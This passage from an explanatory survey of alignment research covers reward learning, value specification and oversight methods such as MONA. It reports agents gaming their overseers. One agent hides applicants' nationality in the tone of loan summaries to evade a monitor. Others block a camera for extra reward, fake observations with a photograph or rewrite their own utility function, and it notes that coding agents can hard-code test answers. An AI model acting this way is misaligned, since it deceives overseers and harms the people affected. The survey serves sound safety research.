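Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return. But the method still needs a probability for every sequence of states given every sequence of observations. That is manageable in the CUDA example, which has seven states. They acknowledge that in a realistic environment people don't form beliefs about the entire state, so the developer would have no such beliefs to model. They suggest modelling beliefs about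 features instead.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. In their model, each behaviour has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator has a belief about that strength. A behaviour's value is a weighted sum of its true strengths, and the developer has to infer the weights.

Their example is an evaluator who reviews code for four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the true weights are −5, −2, 1 and 3, and the evaluator scores these blocks of code:

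| Code block | The evaluator believes it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid and simple | 4 |
| B | Valid, with a syntax error | 1 |
| C | Valid | 3 |

Block C also has a vulnerability, which the evaluator missed. From these scores, the developer can infer weights of 3 for validity, 1 for simplicity and −2 for a syntax error. The weight for a vulnerability could be anything, including a large positive number, because the evaluator never noticed one. A fourth block that is valid but has an obvious vulnerability would score −2, so the missing weight must be −5. The developer can then correct the evaluator's score for block C from 3 to −2.

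In general, the developer can recover the return if the true strengths of every possible behaviour can be reproduced by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed strengths in the examples. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many examples, as long as the developer can infer every weight from the others.

The correction depends on the developer knowing that the evaluator missed the vulnerability in block C. To score new code, the developer must also detect vulnerabilities the evaluator would miss. Lang and Forré assume at this stage that the developer knows the features, their true strengths and the evaluator's beliefs. This is much less than a complete world state, but it includes the information the evaluator lacked about the most important feature in the example.

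Lang and Forré relax this assumption by letting the developer use a different model of the evaluator, with different features. This substitute must be able to represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model could produce. It can do so whenever a linear formula converts its features into the evaluator's, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. If the substitute meets this requirement and leaves no ambiguity of its own, any weights that fit the feedback give the right return. Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of large AI models as the substitute, partly because researchers have found linear maps from such features to concepts that people understand. The drawback is that the substitute's larger set of features always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model.

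### Agents that arrange what they see

If the goal is defined over the observations themselves, nothing hidden can make the score wrong, but the cup-fetching robot can earn its score by taping a photograph of a delivered cup over its lens. If an image of a delivered cup adds 1 to the score and the battery power used on the short route subtracts 0.1, even that route scores only 0.9, while the photograph scores 1.

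Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of ideal agent, which seek rewards, fixed goals, correct predictions or knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent had no reason to use their delusion box, which lets an agent control its own observations, because an agent learns nothing from observations it controls.

The standard reply is to base utility on what the observations are evidence for, as Hibbard does with the states of a learned model. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal still defines utility over action-observation histories but drops the reward signal. The agent considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given what has happened. Since a history includes the agent's actions, these functions can give a low score to a history in which the robot covers its own lens.

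In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) define the designer's utility over sequences of states and the agent's utility over its history of actions and observations. To compare the two, they assign each history the designer's average utility over the state sequences consistent with it. This resembles Hibbard's formula, except that it uses the true probabilities instead of a learned model. They then put both utilities on the same scale and define misalignment as the average absolute difference between them over the histories that the agent's behaviour produces.

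For the photograph, the camera-based utility is 1 and the owner's is 0. For a real delivery, both are 1. Before rescaling, a robot that tapes up the photograph on half its trips has a misalignment of 0.5. A robot with the same utility function that has not discovered the photograph trick has a misalignment of 0. The measure therefore describes how well the two utilities agree in the situations the agent produces now, but does not predict what the agent will do once it discovers the trick.

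A utility based on a model is also vulnerable to changes in the agent's own program. Everitt and Hutter extend the usual framework so that the agent's actions can change its policy or its utility function. They distinguish predictions that account for such changes from predictions that assume the present policy will continue. Suppose the robot can rewrite its utility function to give 1 to everything. If it judges the future by whatever function it will have then, rewriting scores as high as any delivery. If it judges the future by its present function, it can see that rewriting would leave the cup where it is. Basing utility on a model therefore protects against tampering only if the agent uses its present function to judge the future and correctly predicts the effects of tampering.

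### Means that look like ends

Even an evaluator who sees everything may give misleading ratings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. The standard choice formula doesn't distinguish these cases, because it treats every choice as a comparison of the rewards within the records and ignores anything that might follow.

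Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go in a world with three states. The agent can be waiting, preparing or at its goal. When it tries to stop waiting, it usually fails. Once it is preparing, it can stay there or go on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 20, preparing costs 1, and an attempt to stop waiting succeeds one time in 100. Each trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Here are the rewards and the long-term value of being in each state, counting everything that will follow:

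| State | Reward | Long-term value, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 18.6 |
| At the goal | 20 | 19.8 |

An evaluator who compares single steps will reasonably prefer moving into preparation to waiting another step. Marklund and colleagues prove that if evaluators choose by long-term value, and enough such comparisons link all the states, the standard method learns the numbers in the last column instead of the rewards. An agent trained on those numbers stays in preparation forever, because this earns 18.6 per step by the learned scores, compared with about 0.38 for making the trips. By the true rewards, it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

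With these numbers, a reward model that is 93% true reward and only 7% long-term value is enough to make the agent stay in preparation. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this environment. They expect the same problem in other environments where worthwhile states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit, but they have not proved that it is common. Longer records reduce the confusion, because an evaluator who sees more of what follows has less left to anticipate, but they do not remove it.

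The evaluator knows the state exactly, so more sensors would not help here. The error comes from treating a judgement about the future as a reward for the present, then adding up those rewards over time.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

The same ratings are harmless if the agent never adds them up. If an agent that is preparing considers only its next step, it will go on to the goal, since 19.8 is more than 18.6. While waiting, it will keep trying to move on. This is the idea behind rating actions by how promising they look and having the agent maximise only the rating of its current action. Hudson's corrigible agent works similarly, but gets its ratings from predictions under its original goal.

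Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

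r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add all later rewards, which gives an agent a reason to take an early action that makes a later evaluation less reliable. MONA removes that reason even if the overseer would never notice what the early action did.

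This also helps in the CUDA example, where the failure might be invisible after the command runs. An overseer who understands the command and rates it before it runs can see that it suppresses errors, and should rate it at 3, below the 3.5 for ordinary logging.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

| Task | Possible trick | Ordinary training | MONA |
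|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests | High measured reward, poor code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Encode nationality in the summary | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on it |
| Push one block into a hole in front of a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one block |

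The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old language model. In the loan task, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could score higher by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training avoided the penalty by changing the tone of its descriptions. In one case it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but said an otherwise identical English applicant's left "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change made no difference to the agent trained with MONA.

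The camera task is a small version of the delusion box. Each block that falls into the hole earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block falling in. By blocking the camera first, the agent can earn a second reward, which offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval ratings. With poor ratings, an agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task, but a range of planning horizons was still long enough for that and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

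The ratings must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of a model completed each case, and the result of its decision became the approval rating. The agent again learned to encode nationality, because the frozen model responded to the tone of the summary. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rates the action by it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Asking better forecasters to predict the outcome is also risky, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the code.

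MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. An agent learns only strategies whose steps look good to its overseer, so it misses good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players before it turned out to be brilliant, and which MONA would probably not have found. Missing the move would not have made the system safer, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. MONA makes more sense where the measured outcome can be wrong and the overseer can judge individual steps well. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

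MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. A coding agent can still write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers, and a chatbot can still flatter its user. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. Shorter steps make this harder but require more ratings.

Approving actions requires neither complete world states nor a view of the outcome, but the overseer must be able to predict which actions are good. The cup robot's owner can reject the short route without seeing the vase on camera, but only if the owner knows the vase is there. Otherwise, the owner will approve the short route because it is faster.

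## Value learning with missing features and changing concepts

Some methods learn what people want from their actions instead of their ratings. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In an assistance game, the machine and the person act together and share the person's utility function. Only the person knows this function, so the machine has a reason to learn about it as it works. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game.

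### What the machine has to be told

A record of behaviour is not enough for inverse reinforcement learning. In the usual version of the problem, which *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) sets out, the machine already knows the possible states, the possible actions and the probability of each transition. It sees a sequence of states and actions and has to work out the preferences behind them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, also give the machine a list of features. The reward for a state is

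r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + ...

where each f measures one feature and each θ is a weight that the machine has to infer. Finally, the machine needs a model of human choice. For a choice between two options, Shah and colleagues use the same formula that reward models use for comparisons.

None of this requires complete world states. The states have to contain enough information to predict what each action leads to, and the features have to include whatever the person cares about. If a feature is missing, the machine can be badly wrong about the others.

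Suppose the cup-fetching robot watches its owner fetch cups. The short route always delivers the cup but breaks the vase with probability 0.2, and the long route delivers it with probability 0.9. The owner takes the long route 95% of the time, which by the choice formula means that it is better by about 3. If a delivered cup is worth c and a broken vase costs v, then

0.9c − (c − 0.2v) = 0.2v − 0.1c = 3

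If the robot knows that c is 10, it can infer that v is 20. If the vase is not on its list of features, the equation becomes −0.1c = 3, so c is −30. The only listed difference between the routes is that the long one fails more often, so the robot concludes that its owner dislikes getting the cup.

### When an objective leaves something out

An incomplete list can also do harm when every listed weight is right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective, the proxy, covers only some of them. They prove that optimising the proxy can eventually push the person's true utility below any level one cares to name. The theorem has these conditions:

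- True utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact.)
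- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The argument starts with the set of feasible states in which true utility is at least some level u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on a listed one, which raises the proxy score further. A robot that optimises the proxy completely therefore ends up outside the set, where true utility is below u.

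For example, suppose a website's owner cares about ad revenue a and the well-being of its users b, both measured from an ordinary level of 0. Let true utility be

U = (1 − 2^−a) + (1 − 2^−b)

and let the resource limit be a + b ≤ 0. The site starts with low revenue and high well-being, and its recommendation system maximises revenue alone:

| Ad revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
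| −2 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −14.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,022 |

The system helps at first because revenue was too low. After that, each gain in revenue adds less to true utility, and each loss of well-being subtracts more. The last condition matters because if well-being could never fall below −1, the system would stop with revenue at 1 and true utility at −0.5, still higher than at the start.

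Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example with four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the sum of any two gives about 7.1 for each of those and nothing for the others, a total of 14.1. Giving 5 to each of the four would yield 20, so the loss is limited to about 29%. The published NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

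A state in this theorem lists everything the person values and nothing else, so it would omit a grain of dust that nobody cares about. The theorem therefore shows the danger of leaving out valued attributes. Including all of them is a much weaker requirement than describing the whole world.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three remedies, one of which is to make the robot hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In the website example, this would stop the system from doing anything, since revenue can't rise unless well-being falls. They acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes, which is the problem impact measures try to solve.

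Another remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot might sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react, so the person would do best to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unlisted attribute only to raise a listed one. The person should then list the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the extra utility per unit of resources. At the start of the website example, the sensitivity of revenue is about 2.8 and that of well-being about 0.17, so the owner lists revenue. When revenue and well-being both reach 0, their sensitivities are equal and the owner switches the system off.

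The third remedy combines the other two. The proxy covers only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, the robot holds everything else constant, and the person keeps updating the pair. This leads to the best possible state under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit.

Regular revision works only if the person can see how the unlisted attributes are changing. Yet designers often leave out an attribute because it is hard to measure, as with community well-being in the four-attribute example. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

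A complete list wouldn't guarantee a good result either, because the weights could be wrong. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, the list included every state, but slightly wrong rewards still made the agent prepare forever instead of going to its goal.

### Preferences in the present state of the world

People rarely think to mention that they want a vase left unbroken. Shah and colleagues observe that the current state of a room is evidence of what its occupants want, because they have already been acting on their preferences there.

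Suppose the cup robot arrives after its owner has fetched ten cups, and finds the vase intact. An owner who didn't care about the vase would have taken the short route every time, and the vase would have survived with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. An owner who cared would have taken the long route, and the vase would certainly be intact. If the robot initially thought both kinds of owner equally likely, it should now be 90% sure that the owner cares.

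The method of Shah and colleagues, reward learning by simulating the past, generalises this calculation. For each set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the past courses of action that could have led to the present state. It then chooses the weights that make the present state most likely, and combines the resulting reward with the one the designer specified. They compared it with three alternatives in small gridworlds:

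| Task | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change in features | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cross a room without breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Notice that the owner wants apples picked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Notice that the owner wants a toy train's batteries replaced | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
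| Avoid a vase that the owner never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second task, the agent with the penalty immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. In the fourth task, both penalties counted using a battery as damage. The agent using the new method inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, because a battery was gone and the train was running.

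The last row follows from the same reasoning as the first. A vase that was never in the owner's way would be intact whether or not the owner cared about it, so finding it intact is no evidence that the owner cared. If the robot doesn't know where the owner started, it also considers routes on which the owner would have come across the vase, so the intact vase is again evidence that the owner cared about it.

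*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the present state as a choice that the person made from the set of all possible states. These are states of a small model, not complete worlds. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its environment works, and they wrote the features by hand. The method found the weight of one feature, the number of broken vases, but a designer had to think of that feature first.

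*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the handwritten list of features from most of its experiments. One neural network learned features by compressing each state into a few numbers from which it could be reconstructed. Other networks learned to work backwards from a state, guessing the person's last action and the state before it. The method still needs a simulator of the environment.

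It would seem simpler to let one network learn the reward directly from the present state, without separate features. Lindner and colleagues explain why this would fail. A single state contains too little information to show which of its features matter, so the network would probably learn something like

R(s) = 1 if s is exactly the observed state, and 0 otherwise

This is a utility function over full model states, and it fits the evidence perfectly. But it would also make the robot try to keep every detail of the room as it is, including the dust. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features allows the robot to generalise.

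The results were mixed. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance in roughly the same way, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The method needed 50 snapshots to copy a jump closely. Lindner and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which rewards states with features similar to those in the snapshot. For running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 from a single snapshot, compared with 5,730 for simulating the past and 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. For balancing a pendulum, it scored 6 out of 1,000, compared with 303 for simulating the past.

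Lindner and colleagues had to return to handwritten features in the old gridworlds, because a door there was only a location and nothing made a network treat it as important. A network trained to reconstruct a scene learns whatever helps with reconstruction, which may not be what people value. The method also assumes that one person shaped the environment. Lindner and colleagues note that a state can mislead, since a messy room may show only that its owner has been too busy to clean it.

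### The pointers problem

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on what a vase is. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what a machine should learn when people's values concern things in their own model of the world. Most of these things are latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, people infer "a tree" or "a happy person" from light and sound.

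Wentworth argues that the inputs to human values can't be complete low-level states of the world, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. They can't be people's estimates either, because people want others to be happy, not just seem happy. The problem is to find what in the world, or in a machine's model of it, corresponds to the variables that people care about, and to define "corresponds". Some of these variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, correspond to nothing.

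In Wentworth's first example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar world without the genocide. If pictures from other worlds include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. This resembles the failures of evaluators with a limited view, but calling the person's ranking wrong already assumes a true value that the ranking failed to reflect.

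Asking people to rank the AI's actions runs into the same difficulty, because they would have to predict what each action leads to using a model that may be inaccurate or lack the necessary concepts. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering.

Watching people's behaviour helps only with what their choices affect. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whose lives they will never influence, but nothing they do will reveal it. Behaviour also depends on beliefs, and different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this for an observer trying to predict an AI. Their example is a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Two different models of the underlying causes fit everything the observer has seen, but they disagree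 about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure:

| Treatment | Chance of a good outcome, ordinary patients | With the extra drug, first model | With the extra drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The observer knows that the AI wants good outcomes but can't tell which treatment it would choose for the new patients. A machine watching a doctor would have the same difficulty, and it would usually have to infer the doctor's goals as well.

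Wentworth's dilemma is that a machine using the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if the machine uses its own model, that model may contain nothing for the person's values to refer to. Wentworth sees some hope in concepts like "tree". Examining one tree tells you something about the next, so even an alien with a very different model might recognise the pattern they share. This doesn't help when a valued thing, such as a ghost, turns out not to exist. One commenter argued that no general rule should decide what happens then, because people have preferences about that too.

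### When the machine's concepts change

A machine's concepts can also change as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so its goal would no longer have a definite meaning. Defining utility over the agent's inputs would avoid this problem, since they stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the inputs are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

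De Blanc translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then averages the old utilities under that distribution. A program searches for translations in both directions that let either model stand in for the other. To test a pair of translations, the program takes a state of one model, translates it into the other, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The best pair brings these predictions, and predictions of what the agent will sense, as close as possible to those of the model the state came from.

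In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation that the program found in ten runs was:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
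| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But if it had originally wanted to stand in cell 2, and valued that at 1, the new cell 2 would be worth 1 and the new cell 3 about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in cell 2. If the agent was there to guard a vase next to that cell, the new cell 3 might be worth nothing. The translation preserves the models' predictions about sensors and movements, which may not include what made a state valuable.

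De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, works only for models with finitely many hidden states, and takes too much computation for large models.

Stuart Armstrong hoped to build a utility function by combining many partial preferences, which are judgements that someone makes within their own mental model about situations that differ in only a few ways. For example, an owner can prefer an intact vase to a broken one without considering the dust, the temperature or the rest of the universe. But a partial preference doesn't determine what to do when some neglected detail changes, and people disagree about the rules for extending it.

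Armstrong calls the resulting problem model splintering. A concept splinters when a better model offers several natural ways to extend it, and they disagree. Suppose that in the robot's training, every intact vase holds water and has no cracks, and every broken vase is cracked and leaks. Let W be 1 if a vase holds water and N be 1 if it has no cracks. Then every reward of the form

R = αW + (1 − α)N

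gives 1 to each intact vase and 0 to each broken one. A mended vase that holds water but shows its cracks gets α, which the training never determined. It could be 0, 1 or even 3, since weights of 3 and −2 fit the ordinary vases perfectly.

Armstrong advises looking for this kind of disagreement and, when it appears, asking people or acting more cautiously. The approach deals only with changes the machine encounters, so no one has to define "intact" for every possible universe. Armstrong deliberately describes models by their features, because nobody has direct access to complete worlds.

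What counts as a natural extension remains unclear. A reward for every intact vase except one particular vase in Cardiff also fits the training, and only some standard of simplicity rules it out. A commenter pointed out that a program that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by colour, and will then call a white cat a dog. Its features haven't changed, so a test that looks only for changes in the model would miss the error. People themselves sometimes have no answer, as in Armstrong's example of honour, a concept that has split into several ideas since people first valued it.

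### Caring about what nobody observes

People care about things that nobody will ever observe, such as the fate of a missing friend. One could take this as a reason to define utility over complete world states, since a utility function over observations would ignore the friend's fate.

We can express the same concern using events. Suppose someone assigns a desirability of 10 to "my friend is living happily" and 0 to the alternative. An action that raises the probability of this event from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected desirability by 1, even if the person never learns whether the friend is happy. This is the Jeffrey–Bolker approach. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out that it puts tables and chairs on an equal footing with quarks. A person can think about either without having to build one out of the other.

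Latent variables can also keep a goal defined when an agent meets something it hadn't considered. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent whose utility depends on the values of a finite set of variables. The agent may observe only some of these variables and is unsure how they affect each other. The model specifies what the agent would believe after any evidence, including evidence it had thought impossible. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras. The governor hadn't considered breeding, but "fewer cobras" still describes the goal after the surprise.

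The drawback is that the machine has to understand the event or variable as the person does, even after the machine's concepts change, and Kosoy's objection to the event-based theory applies here too. With complete worlds, "my friend is happy" would have a definite answer in every world, whatever anyone believed, but somebody would still have to write a function that finds a happy friend in an arrangement of quarks. If people's own concept of happiness is vague, the function would also have to settle cases they have never settled. Values about things people don't observe are therefore a good argument against utilities over observations, but they don't show that anyone needs complete worlds.

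A machine can use a person's variables without adopting their beliefs. Halpern and colleagues also imagine a tribe that has never missed its dawn ritual, because its members believe that the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, so they never see a reason to change their minds. A machine that knows the sun will rise anyway could let them sleep through the ritual if they value only the sunrise, but it should not if they have come to value the ritual as well. Their behaviour would look the same in both cases.

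### Uncertainty within a fixed list

The machine in an assistance game is uncertain about what people want, but Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this uncertainty covers only which utility function a person has. The machine assumes that the person has one, and the possible states and actions are fixed in advance. Assistance games may therefore be less suited to missing features and changing concepts than they seem.

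The point about fixed lists follows from how probabilities are updated. A machine multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence. If no hypothesis mentions the vase, "the owner cares about the vase" has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The robot that inferred a value of −30 for the cup had no hypothesis that mentioned the vase, so more observations would have made it more confident in the same mistake.

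Spizzirri adds that a machine's own actions can split a concept. A designer might define consent as explicit approval. If an AI assistant later builds such a close relationship with its users that they approve almost anything, their approval no longer implies free consent, but the original definition doesn't distinguish the two. Spizzirri argues that retraining on recent data would only replace one fixed target with another. Spizzirri calls for values that develop through continuous interaction, but says it is an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

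*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) gives the best answer to the objection about fixed lists. Its "open-universe assistance games" represent a person's preferences as a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, and the set of goals can change during a conversation. If the owner of the cup robot mentions the vase for the first time, the robot can add "keep the vase intact" to the list, even though no designer anticipated it. In three text-based domains, agents that explicitly tracked goals followed people's preferences better than agents that had only the conversation as context. The goals are also readable, so people could correct them.

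This removes the need to list every possible goal in advance, but it doesn't help if the owner never mentions the vase and the robot never asks about it. It also leaves open Spizzirri's other objection, that some values can't be combined into one utility function because they have no common measure. Benavoli and colleagues' incomplete preferences partly answer this, but Spizzirri argues that a machine must still pick one action, either through a hidden weighting or arbitrarily. People face the same problem, so it seems a better argument for consulting them about hard cases than for giving up on explicit goals.

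A goal stated in ordinary language also depends on how well the machine understands the words. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a test designed for people shows that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do. Otherwise, a model could pass the test and still use the concept in a way that no person would. For example, a robot might define "intact" perfectly and then call a vase with a missing base intact. In May 2026, researchers found that language models, unlike the people they tested, classified some vegetables as fruit and some non-weapons as weapons.

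Since *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth has looked for "natural latents", variables that different minds should arrive at because they summarise the same patterns in the world. If human values mostly concerned such variables, much of the translation would happen automatically. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay, says this literature has big gaps. It argues that mathematical claims about concepts should come with a range of concrete, precisely worked examples, and that the examples available so far are unsatisfactory.
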